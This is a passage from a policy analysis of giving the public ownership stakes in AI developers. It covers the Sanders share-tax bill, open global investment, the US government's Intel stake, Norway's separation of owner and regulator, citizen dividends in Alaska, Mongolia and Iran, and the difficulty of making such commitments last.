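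Each company would issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to the fund, leaving the existing owners with half. The bill's justification is that AI is a public resource because companies built it from humanity's books, code and conversations. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies differ from the industries that normally feed such funds. Norway's government owned the oil under its seabed before anyone drilled for it, whereas Anthropic's shares already belong to people who bought or earned them. The strength of the public's claim depends on how much the writers and programmers contributed compared with the engineers and investors, and that comparison gives no reason to choose exactly 50%.

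A less noticed rule would require a company to give the fund another share whenever it later issued one to an investor or employee. This would have a large effect on the pace of AI. Suppose a company is worth $900 billion after paying the tax, with the fund and the private owners each holding half. It then sells $100 billion of new shares to build a data centre.

| | Before ($bn) | After, if the data centre adds 100 ($bn) | After, if it adds 200 ($bn) |
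|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 450 | 500 | 550 |
| New investors | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Old private owners | 450 | 400 | 450 |
| Whole company | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The data centre must be worth twice its cost before the old owners break even. The company could avoid this by borrowing or by spending its profits, so the rule would be hardest on companies with small profits and an enormous need for money, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That may appeal to people who want AI development to slow down, but it won't appeal to those worried about Chinese competitors, which wouldn't face the rule.

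The $200 million threshold also creates a problem for smaller companies. Crossing it would cost the owners of a $4 billion start-up $2 billion, so many start-ups would stop just short of it or try to sell something else.

### Who would use the votes

Under the U.S. Senate text, a seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. The president would nominate members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could come from one party. Members would serve five years and could not own AI shares. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have weakened such protections, so a president might be able to dismiss members more easily than the bill allows.

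The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency, but it would not have to seek high returns. Its directors could put these goals ahead of shareholders' interests without fear of being sued. This mandate is much firmer than a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, and in the launch-or-wait example it should lead the directors to wait.

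However, the bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this, because every director the commission appointed would be pursuing the same goals. American law already bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors for the same reason. Even if the ban works, it could also prevent the most useful thing a common owner could do in a race, which is to make every developer wait, because a company's lawyers could plausibly call that coordination. The bill should expressly allow the commission to require common safety measures.

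Giving the fund half of every class of share would also conflict with structures that already protect the public. Read literally, the requirement would force Anthropic to issue a second Class T share, giving the commission as much say as the Long-Term Benefit Trust over a majority of the board. If the two disagreed about a director, neither could outvote the other. Anthropic would also have to issue a second Class F share to match the founders' single one.

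### Splitting off the AI businesses

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, every company it covers would have to become a pure AI business. Such a company couldn't run or invest in anything else, share directors with a company outside AI, or be owned by a company with other business. Google, Microsoft and Meta would have to split off their AI operations, and SpaceX would have to give up xAI. Amazon and Google couldn't keep their shares in Anthropic.

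Separating AI businesses from their parent companies makes the share tax workable, because otherwise the government would have to take half of Google's advertising business or guess how much of Google is AI. It also stops a rich parent from subsidising an AI business with profits from elsewhere. But 90 days is hardly a credible deadline. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to break itself up and didn't finish until January 1984. An AI business that suddenly lost its parent's cash would need to sell new shares, and for each one it sold, it would have to give another to the fund.

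### Shares for anyone who can pay

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop the most advanced AI under government rules, and that anyone in the world, including foreign governments, be able to buy their shares. He argues that this could work soon because it relies on existing company law and stock markets, while a new international laboratory would take years to negotiate.

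Shared ownership might also calm a race between countries. A government that expects to lose everything if a foreign company wins has a reason to race, steal or sabotage. If it owned 10% of that company, it would lose less. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this reduces enmity, which makes every team safer. The effect depends on the foreign government believing it will get its money. The United States can block foreign purchases on security grounds, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. China might reasonably doubt that the United States government would let it collect large profits from American AI.

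The weakness of open investment is that people need money to buy shares. Anthropic's listing already opened the company to much of the world, but at the December peak one share cost as much as someone on $2 a day earns in two months. Open investment would spread the gains among people and states with savings, and a poor country would get a share only if somebody bought one for it.

| Proposal | How the public gets shares | Amount | Votes |
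|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's April fund | Left for governments and companies to agree | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| OpenAI's July offer | Gift, ideally from every leading developer | 5% | No terms announced |
| Sanders bill | Tax paid in new shares | 50%, kept at 50% | Yes, through a commission |
| Open global investment | People and governments buy them | Whatever they can afford | Those attached to the shares |

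### Where the American plans stand

None of these plans has given Americans a public stake in a leading developer. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, another name for a public wealth fund. No fund existed by June 2026, when he called government stakes in AI companies "a partnership with the American public" and promised to look into them, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payments. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials were considering putting any shares in either a sovereign fund or Trump Accounts.

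The Congressional Research Service reported in August that no details of Trump's discussions had become public by July. In October, Cameron still described the fund as an idea under discussion. Axios expects a deal with the developers to need an act of Congress, because the government took its Intel shares under a law written for chip factories.

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee the day he introduced it. By mid-August it had one sponsor and the committee had taken no action, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court, probably arguing that taking half a company is a seizure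 of property and not a tax.

### Would a government go easy on its own companies?

Supporters of public shareholdings want the public to have both money and a say in company decisions. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Critics expect ownership to influence the government instead. A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it delays one of the developer's launches, so it may delay fewer launches.

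The money from a small public stake is, by itself, a weak temptation for regulators. In the launch-or-wait example, a treasury with a 5% stake gained 0.75 from launching, while the public lost 205. The American government also already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. A 5% stake would raise its interest in an extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25, and it is unclear why 25 cents would corrupt regulators when 21 has not. The temptation would grow much more with a 50% stake, which would raise the government's interest to about 60 cents.

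Unlike tax revenue, share prices react immediately. If a safety order knocked 10% off the value of a $2.2 trillion company, a 5% public stake would lose $11 billion the same day. The lost tax revenue would be spread over years and would be unlikely to make the news. If the shares were held in children's accounts, millions of parents would see the loss too. A minister may care more about headlines reporting that loss than about a 5% risk of a disaster that will probably not happen while they are in office.

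The Decoder also raises the concern that a government with a stake is more likely to rescue a failing developer. Investors who expect a rescue will tolerate more risk. The Sanders bill would stop the fund from paying for a rescue, but Congress could still pay for one with other money.

The usual safeguards each solve only part of the problem. Non-voting shares stop politicians from running the company, but the government keeps its financial interest and gives up the say in company decisions that supporters wanted. Even if independent managers keep a fund's votes away from ministers, a president can still pressure the regulator to protect the fund's value. Holding shares across the whole sector prevents the government from favouring one developer over another, but not from favouring AI developers in general. A government that adopted all of these safeguards would still need a regulator it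 couldn't easily push around.

Evidence from the telephone industry supports this. In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied 15 European countries from 1997 to 2003. New phone companies had to pay the old national company to connect calls to its customers, and regulators controlled the fee. Where the state owned more of the old company, the fee tended to be higher, which helped the state's company and hurt its rivals. The effect was smaller where the regulator was legally more independent of the government.

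David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found a similar pattern in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). Public organisations broke American clean air and safe drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalised. Most of these public organisations belonged to local governments and were regulated by another level of government, so the regulators had no profits to protect. The regulators may have found it harder to punish a town than a company because the town's taxpayers would pay the fine. A national fund with a minority stake would be less involved in the business than a town that runs its own waterworks.

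These studies make the critics' fear credible for large stakes. The telephone study also identifies the remedy, but the United States does not have it in place for AI. In July the White House itself was deciding when OpenAI could release its models, so the official who would gain politically if the fund rose in value would also be the regulator.

### What Washington has done with Intel

The Intel deal came about in an alarming way. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan visited the White House a few days later. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would become one of its largest shareholders, and Trump stopped calling for Tan to resign.

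The government has little say in how Intel is run, because it has no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors, with limited exceptions. It paid $20.47 a share, below the market price. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400% amid a broad rally in chip stocks, according to Axios, which would make the government's $8.9 billion investment worth more than $40 billion on paper.

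The public also gave up conditions attached to Intel's grants. Intel was due to receive most of the original grants as it reached milestones in building factories, and the government could reclaim money or share in unexpectedly high profits. The new deal ended the reclaiming and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received and released the rest of the factory grants without waiting for the milestones. In the terms used for AI developers, the government traded part of an outcome link (payments that depended on what Intel built) for a profit share (stock that pays off however Intel makes its money).

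It is hard to tell whether the government has favoured Intel since taking its stake. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in September 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part. He may be right, but Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips to China, so people were bound to question this. Intel warned investors that the government's stake might hurt its foreign sales, which bring in about three quarters of its revenue. An American AI developer partly owned by the government would face the same risk when selling to European hospitals or ministries.

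The government's Intel deal includes a term worth copying, a warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which the government can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. Giving up that majority could therefore cost Intel's owners money. A similar warrant could penalise a developer for launching a system before it passed an agreed test. In the launch-or-wait example, suppose an early launch entitled the public to 16% of the company for nothing. Launching would be worth 79.8 to the other owners and waiting 80, so they would wait. With an ordinary 16% stake, which the public would hold either way, launching would still be worth more to them than waiting. The warrant also works under limited liability, because the public collects its payment from successful launches.

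### How Norway separates owner from regulator

Norway's government owns 67% of Equinor, the oil company formerly called Statoil, and also regulates it. When parliament set up Statoil in 1972, it created a separate directorate to provide technical oversight, while the ministry set policy. Since 2004, safety and oil resource management have had separate regulators. In 2022 the government moved its Equinor shares from the petroleum ministry to the trade ministry, so the minister who awards drilling licences no longer votes the shares. Ministers don't sit on company boards, and the state acts through shareholder meetings like any other owner.

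Norway's regulator and prosecutors have still acted publicly against the state's own oil company. After a gas blowout on the Snorre A platform in 2004, investigators blamed serious failures at Statoil, and prosecutors fined it 80 million kroner. This is only one case, and the fine was trivial for Statoil.

Other countries may not be able to copy the arrangement. In *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011), Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared the oil industry's performance in ten oil-producing countries. Separating the roles had worked where a country had both capable officials and real political competition, but it sometimes made matters worse where officials lacked the skill. They did not assess safety, but the lesson applies to AI, where few governments have enough experts to staff one strong regulator, let alone a fund that can challenge a developer's risk estimates.

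Norway's pension fund avoids the conflict in another way. It invests the country's oil wealth only abroad, spreads it over thousands of companies and may hold no more than 10% of the votes in any of them. Norwegian ministers don't regulate Nvidia or Microsoft, so the fund's shares in those companies put little pressure on the ministers. Most countries could do the same with AI, since the leading developers are based abroad. The United States can't, because the companies it would most need to regulate are mostly American.

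Norway's parliament loosened the ethical rules of even this fund, one of the world's most carefully designed public owners, when they threatened to become expensive. In November 2025 it suspended the rules under which the fund sells shares in companies for ethical reasons. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies, which were among its biggest holdings. Parliament had good financial reasons for the suspension, since a fund that sold those shares would no longer track the market.

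### Signs of failure

The managers' careers are the first thing to check when judging whether a fund is independent of the government. Its independence is doubtful if its head came straight from a campaign or a minister's office, or if members leave soon after the government changes. Published shareholder votes also help show whether politics is steering the fund. The Sanders bill would require publication every quarter, while Norway's fund announces most of its votes five days before the meeting, when other shareholders can still respond. If the votes follow the government's current disputes, the fund is not independent in practice.

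Trading permits for shares or money is worse, because it corrupts the regulator as well as the fund. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia and AMD gained permission to export chips after agreeing to share revenue with the government. Sharing revenue didn't make the chips any safer to export, and if they were already safe, the companies shouldn't have had to pay. An auditor should put every transfer of shares on the same timeline as every licence, release approval and dropped investigation involving the company. A fund could avoid suspicion of such trades by refusing gifts from any company awaiting a government decision, and by taking shares only under a formula that applies to all developers.

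If one company makes up 40% of a fund and loses half its value, the fund loses 20%, and the government will come under pressure to prevent that loss. This risk grows as a developer succeeds, because its shares rise in value until they dominate the fund. The fund's managers should therefore be required to sell down any holding above a fixed limit, on a published schedule, so that ministers don't have to decide when to sell.

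## Paying dividends to citizens

Before a public wealth fund can pay citizens a dividend, someone must decide how much to pay, how often and to whom. A government can also pay a dividend directly from a dedicated tax, without owning shares.

### How much to pay each year

The simplest rule is to pay out a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year, so the dividend halves if the fund's value does. A fund that pays out 5% a year keeps growing slowly if its shares gain 7% a year after inflation, but loses about a fifth of its value in ten years if they gain only 3%.

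Many funds soften such falls by paying a percentage of their average value over several years. Suppose a fund has been worth $7 trillion for years and then loses half its value. Its five-year average is still $6.3 trillion, so a 5% payout comes to $315 billion instead of $175 billion. Citizens hardly notice the crash at first, but the fund pays out 9% of what it has left. That is harmful unless prices recover, and with AI companies it would be very hard to know whether they will.

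A fund can instead pay out a share of its yearly earnings, which protects it in a bad year because it pays no dividend when it earns nothing. But OpenAI loses money and pays its shareholders nothing, so a fund holding its stock would have earnings only when it sold shares. A government that wanted a bigger dividend could order more sales.

Revenue from a dedicated tax depends on sales or profits rather than share prices, so the dividend could survive a stock-market crash if customers kept buying. However, paying out everything the tax raises leaves no savings.

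Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the shares of large AI companies for a fund that pays out a fixed 5% of its market value each year. The U.S. Senate summary values the fund at $7 trillion, which would make the annual payout $350 billion. Profitable chipmakers could supply some of that in dividends, but the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise much of the rest. For comparison, Anthropic's record stock-market listing raised $81.3 billion. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies kept making no profit, he answered, "We will see what happens". He added that Americans couldn't lose money on shares they had got for nothing, which is true but doesn't explain where the cash would come from.

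### What each person would get

The table divides several holdings among 340 million Americans.

| Holding | Value ($bn) | Each, if paid out once | Each per year, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at its early-2026 valuation | 42.6 | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI, at its November valuation | 62.5 | $184 | $9 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, at the December peak | 103 | $303 | $15 |
| The fund in the Sanders bill | 7,000 | $20,600 | $1,030 |

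A 5% stake in one developer is worth almost nothing to each citizen. Even the Sanders fund would pay each citizen less than $90 a month. Paying everyone $1,000 a month at the same payout rate would take a fund of about $82 trillion, roughly the value of the American stock market.

Each person gets much more if fewer people are paid. The Sanders fund's $350 billion would give 10 million displaced workers $35,000 each. But officials would have to decide who had lost a job to AI rather than for some other reason, and some people would lose the payment if they found work. An equal payment to everyone avoids both problems.

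Even an equal payment needs rules about who qualifies. Alaska, which has paid residents a dividend since 1982, originally planned to give each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The US Supreme Court struck down that plan, and the state switched to equal payments. Applicants now qualify after a year of residence, including children, permanent residents and refugees, but not people imprisoned for a felony in the previous year. In 2024 the state paid about 84% of its population.

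Elon Musk has made a narrower pledge of one SpaceX share for "every kid in America", according to *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026). Anthropic hasn't said whether Americans will receive any of its fund's shares directly (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*).

### Which way the link runs

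A dividend from AI shares makes the public's income depend on how well the developer does. Unlike an outcome link, which ties the developer's income to public welfare, the dividend doesn't change what the developer earns from launching early or waiting. It can affect that choice only by changing which laws voters want.

Supporters expect dividends to make voters friendlier to AI. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), proposes a National AI Dividend Fund and cites a poll in which 65% of the public thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while only 7% expected them to be shared fairly. Byrne fears that workers who see nothing in AI for themselves will be slow to adopt it. President Trump similarly predicted that giving something back to the public would make AI "very popular" (Fortune, 2026).

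Both men are describing support for AI, which is different from support for sharing its profits. A dividend could protect the public's share because people notice when a regular payment shrinks, and a cut would affect every household at once. A change to a tax credit or a trust deed may pass without comment.

The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues against such dividends because workers replaced by AI would come to depend on the profits of the companies that replaced them. If a new safety law cut the price of AI shares by 20%, a family of four would eventually lose about $820 a year under the Sanders bill. A couple with two good salaries could easily absorb that loss, but a couple who had both lost their jobs to AI might be relying on the money, so the people with the best reason to want restraint on AI companies would be least able to afford it.

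The post concedes that a financial stake doesn't always decide policy. Britain taxes fossil fuels and has still promoted electric cars, and governments that tax cigarettes also restrict them. A voter who did the sums might favour restraint too. In the launch-or-wait example, launching early adds $7.5 billion to the expected value of a half share in the developer, or $22 per American, but leaves the public $205 billion worse off on average, or about $600 each if the whole public is American. But voters, like ministers, may care more about an immediate rise in the share price than about a 5% chance of disaster.

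How much a dividend hinders regulation depends on its size. With a 5% stake in OpenAI, the same 20% fall would cost each citizen about $2 a year, which is unlikely to change anyone's vote. A dividend large enough to live on would be a much bigger obstacle.

Spreading the fund's investments would reduce this conflict. Alaska built its fund with oil money but invested it widely. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) notes that oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016, so a bad year for Alaskan oil has little direct effect on that year's dividend under the formula. An AI fund could do the same by gradually selling its original shares and buying a broad mix of shares worldwide, although a global index fund today would still hold a lot of AI stock.

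### Alaska's formula

Alaskan legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million. In 1976 voters responded by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, which must receive at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties. The constitution bars the state from spending the fund's principal, but the legislature can spend its earnings.

Until 2016 Alaska set the dividend by formula, dividing 10.5% of the fund's total realised earnings over five years (about half of an average year's earnings) among eligible applicants. The averaging delayed the effects of the 2008 financial crisis but did not prevent them. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows the dividend falling from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012, then jumping from $900 to $1,884 in 2014, when the worst year dropped out of the average. Someone who received every payment from 1982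 to 2024 would have collected $52,831.

Jones and Marinescu tested whether the money discouraged work. Nearly everyone in Alaska gets it, so they had no comparison group within the state. They combined other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, into a "synthetic Alaska" whose employment matched the real state's before 1982, and compared the two up to 2014.

Employment differed by only 0.1 percentage points on average, though the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3. Part-time work rose by 1.8 points, or 17%, mostly among married women. Some people may have cut their hours, while others may have taken part-time jobs instead of not working. Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend led some people to work less but also created jobs when people spent it in local shops. A small trial would miss the second effect because it depends on everyone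 receiving the money.

This is good evidence that a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year doesn't make large numbers of people quit work. It is much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to replace wages, or about an economy where AI has made jobs scarce.

### How Alaska's politicians took over the dividend

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for dividends, as Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?* recounts, and the payment fell from $2,072 to $1,022. The next year, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that legislators didn't have to follow the formula, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The formula is still in state law, but the legislature now sets the amount when it writes the budget.

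| Year | Formula would have paid (about) | Alaskans received |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,350 | $1,100 |
| 2023 | $3,900 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $3,500 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $3,900 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $3,900 | $1,200 |

The 2017 estimate comes from Alaska Public Media (2017), the 2023 estimate from the Juneau Empire, and the 2024 and 2025 estimates from the Petersburg Pilot and Must Read Alaska. The latest comes from *PFD cuts leave money on the table* by Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends.

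The legislature had a real use for the money. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and the fund pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year (Brooks, 2025, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). In 2025 the state couldn't afford both a proposed increase in school funding and the dividend Alaskan senators had favoured, which was 25% of the money the state draws from the fund.

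Cutting an equal payment takes the same amount from everyone. Losing $2,700 takes about 13.5% of a $20,000 income but 1.35% of a $200,000 income. Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman as calling the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed."

The dividend's popularity has kept it alive but hasn't stopped the legislature from departing from its formula. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full payment, but he never persuaded the legislature to do it.

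Alaska's experience also suggests that Americans might receive less than the $1,030 in the Sanders plan. Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, nearly six times as much per person as the Sanders fund would hold. A 5% payout would give each Alaskan $6,000, but they received $1,200 because the state spends most of the money on services. The Sanders bill would also let Congress use the payout for health care, education and housing. If Congress used three quarters of it this way, each American would get about $257.

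### Mongolia's coal shares

Mongolia gave its citizens shares in a company instead of a claim on a fund. In April 2012 parliament distributed 14.75% of the state coal company Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, giving each citizen 1,072 shares, according to gogo.mn's *Earnings per share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi stands at MNT 48*. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that officials had estimated each citizen's shares might be worth about $300.

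The shares paid nothing until 2020. In 2024 each citizen with a full allotment received 285,000 tugriks (about $84) before tax, or 256,000 after tax (AKIpress, *Citizens of Mongolia to receive Erdenes Tavantolgoi 2023 dividend in April*, 2024). The company approved the same amount in 2025, but for 2026 it approved 63,242 tugriks (about $18) after tax (Oyun-Erdene, *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30*, 2026). That was about three quarters less than the after-tax payment in 2024, mainly because the company earned less. A dividend from one AI developer's profits could vary at least as much.

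Citizens also couldn't sell their shares, so they could only collect the dividend. In *Shares are of real value only when they can be traded*, a Mongolian mining journalist argued for letting people trade them, partly because voters would supposedly punish any politician whose careless remarks lowered the price. That might restrain populists in Mongolia, but if citizens held tradable AI shares, it might also deter a minister from announcing a safety investigation.

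When the government asked citizens in 2025 how they wanted to receive the dividend, 243,000 of the first 256,000 to answer chose cash and 12,000 chose to save it (gogo.mn, 2025). Early respondents may not be typical, but a government that wants AI wealth to last for decades probably can't rely on individuals to save it.

### Iran's cash transfers

Iran's experiment was the largest of the three. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had long subsidised, and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month in compensation. That was about $45 at the official exchange rate and more than a quarter of the typical household's income per person.

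*Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) found no general fall in work, although young people may have been an exception. The payments were far larger relative to income than Alaska's, so this finding usefully adds to Jones and Marinescu's. But the study covers only the early years, when people may not yet have known whether the money would last.

The law had reserved for households about half of the extra revenue from higher prices, but the payments cost more than all of that revenue, and the government borrowed to cover part of the gap. The government also fixed the payment in rials. Sanctions and a falling currency then drove up prices, and by early 2014 the transfer had lost more than half its buying power. The amount stayed at 455,000 rials until 2022, when the government introduced larger payments for most people. By then the old amount was worth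 roughly $1.50 on the open market, and no politician had to vote for a cut. A dividend set in cash needs an automatic inflation adjustment from the start and a source of money that can keep up with it.

### Anthropic's "digital dividend"

The phrase "digital dividend" entered the AI debate mainly through Anthropic, whose proposal is more tentative than news reports make it sound. The Financial Express, for example, describes Anthropic as exploring payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) groups possible responses by how high unemployment goes. It mentions digital dividends "funded by taxes on the digital sector" only in the tier for unemployment above any historical peak, in a list of possible revenue sources. The framework gives no tax rate, payment amount or starting date, and Anthropic writes of this tier, "We are not yet ready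 to advocate specific policies."

For milder conditions, Anthropic prefers investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults and could hold shares in AI companies. It admits that these accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

The framework cites *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025), by the same economist who studied Alaska. She sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, according to the newsletter Empiricrafting. *Resilient by Design* proposes two programmes. One would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and insurance against lower wages. The other, the digital dividend, would pay everyone a small amount that the government could raise if jobs became permanently scarce. If payments started small, the government would already know how to reach everyone when larger ones were needed. During the pandemic, many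 American states took months to deliver emergency unemployment benefits through outdated computer systems.

The size of the dividend depends heavily on whether the tax covers only AI companies or the whole digital sector. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion a year at that rate. A 5% tax on that annual revenue would raise $2 billion, about $6 per American. The five largest American technology companies together take in roughly $2 trillion a year worldwide, and 5% of that would pay each American about $300. Customers would probably bear part of the tax through higher prices.

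Unlike the dividend, the tax might change what companies do. Anthropic's list also includes levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Such a levy would make it slightly more expensive to replace a clerk with software. But it would apply equally to a model that screens for cancer and one that writes spam, so it would do little to favour safer or more useful systems.

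### People in other countries

The Sanders bill would pay people in America, but AI may also displace workers in countries that own none of the companies. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* warns that the countries hosting leading AI developers may capture most of the value, while countries that depend on cheap labour are especially exposed. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an American AI model, the Philippines loses the wages and can't tax the bank or the developer on the saving.

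Sharing the Sanders payout among the world's 8.3 billion people would give each about $42 a year. That is three weeks' income for someone living on $2 a day, and much less than most Americans would expect from companies based in their country. American politicians have little reason to propose it, since people in other countries can't vote for them. Delivering the money would also be difficult. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection.

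Anthropic's proposals are for the United States, though its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the principles behind them as "intended to be global". A principle of sharing gains broadly could require payments to other countries, or only that each country share what it can collect with its own citizens. The second reading would leave a poor country with very little.

Countries with many paying customers have more options. Britain has taxed some digital companies' British sales at 2% since 2020, which raises about £800 million a year, or £12 per resident. A similar tax on AI services wouldn't require Britain to own any shares, although the United States has threatened tariffs over such taxes. Byrne proposes that the state instead take a share of the profits when public land, electricity connections or data help a company succeed. Both approaches depend on having something the developers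 want. A country with few customers and no data centres would need a contract that named its people as recipients before the profits arrived.

### Warning signs

An independent auditor should publish both the amount the formula would have paid and the amount people received. In 2017 the Anchorage resident Andrée McLeod had to press Alaskan officials for the formula's figure, and Alaska Public Media eventually worked it out from state data. A gap in one year may reflect an emergency, but Alaska's has lasted for a decade, and by 2026 residents were getting less than a third of the formula amount.

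Inflation can erode the value of the fund's principal even if nobody spends it. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* explains that protecting the principal from inflation requires the legislature to approve a transfer from the fund's earnings every year. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026), an article on a site that uses AI to write its stories, reports that no such transfer took place for the second year in a row. The earnings that were not transferred are still invested, but legislators can spend them. At 3% inflation, principal without this protection loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years.

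It is harder to prove that politicians raise dividends because of elections. Brooks notes that Alaskan lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. Payments averaged about $2,060 in 2022, 2024 and 2026, compared with $1,140 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. But high oil prices helped fund the unusually large 2022 dividend, and the whole increase in 2026 was a $200 "energy relief" payment. In Mongolia, when the coal company announced its 2020 dividend, it promised to pay before the parliamentary election. Its 2024 payment came about two months before another election. A fixed payment date and a ban on one-off supplements in election years would remove much of the temptation to use dividends to win votes.

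## Making the arrangement hard to undo

Alaska's legislature cut the dividend when the state ran short of money, and OpenAI dropped its profit cap when profits above the cap began to look likely. Both changes came just as keeping the arrangement became expensive. Anyone designing a new one should work out in advance who will want to end it and what could stop them.

### Why cheap promises become expensive

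Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that looks best today may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott give the example of a government that announces it won't pay for flood defences on a flood plain, to keep people from building there. Once houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government pays after all. People who foresee this build anyway.

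A developer that promises to share its wealth gains goodwill and idealistic recruits early, but may not have to pay for years. By the time payment is due, it has already had most of the benefits of the promise. This is true even if its founders were sincere when they made it.

Suppose a company's owners have promised away a share *s* of its value *V*. Trying to escape the promise costs them *K* in legal fees, lost staff and concessions to officials, and succeeds with probability *p*. Trying pays if

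*p* × *s* × *V* > *K*.

If the share is 10% and an attempt to undo the arrangement costs $5 billion with a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth making once the company is worth more than $100 billion. A company worth $20 billion would take 17 years to reach that value if it grew by 10% a year, but only 2.3 years if it doubled every year. Rapid growth leaves very little time to strengthen a weak promise.

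A promise may also stop working long before anyone breaks it if people expect it to fail. In the launch-or-wait example, a cap of 60 made the developer wait, because waiting paid 60 and launching paid 57. If the developer expects to escape the cap with probability *q*, launching is worth 57 + 38*q* and waiting is worth 60 + 20*q*, so it launches if *q* is more than one in six. The 8% outcome link is even more fragile, since a 9% chance of cancellation is enough to make launching pay more.

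Fast AI progress adds other pressures. Developers keep needing new capital, which gives new investors repeated chances to demand better terms, as SoftBank did. Rivals that have made no such promises can spend the equivalent money on chips and staff. Legal definitions also go out of date. The Sanders bill covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, so a developer that found a much more efficient training method could build a more dangerous system that falls below the threshold.

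### Four questions to ask

A designer can test any arrangement with four questions:

1. Who gains if it ends, and how much?
2. Who has the power to end it?
3. How fast could they do it?
4. Who can stop them, and would they want to?

The designer should answer the first question as if the company were worth ten times what it is today, and should count staff and suppliers as well as investors. The answer to the second question should include anyone the company can't operate without, even if the charter gives them no vote.

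The last two questions belong together because a remedy that arrives too late may be useless. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, and in March 2025 the judge declined to freeze the company's restructuring while the case continued. OpenAI announced its new structure that May and completed it in October, but the case didn't reach a jury until spring 2026.

### The locks and how to pick them

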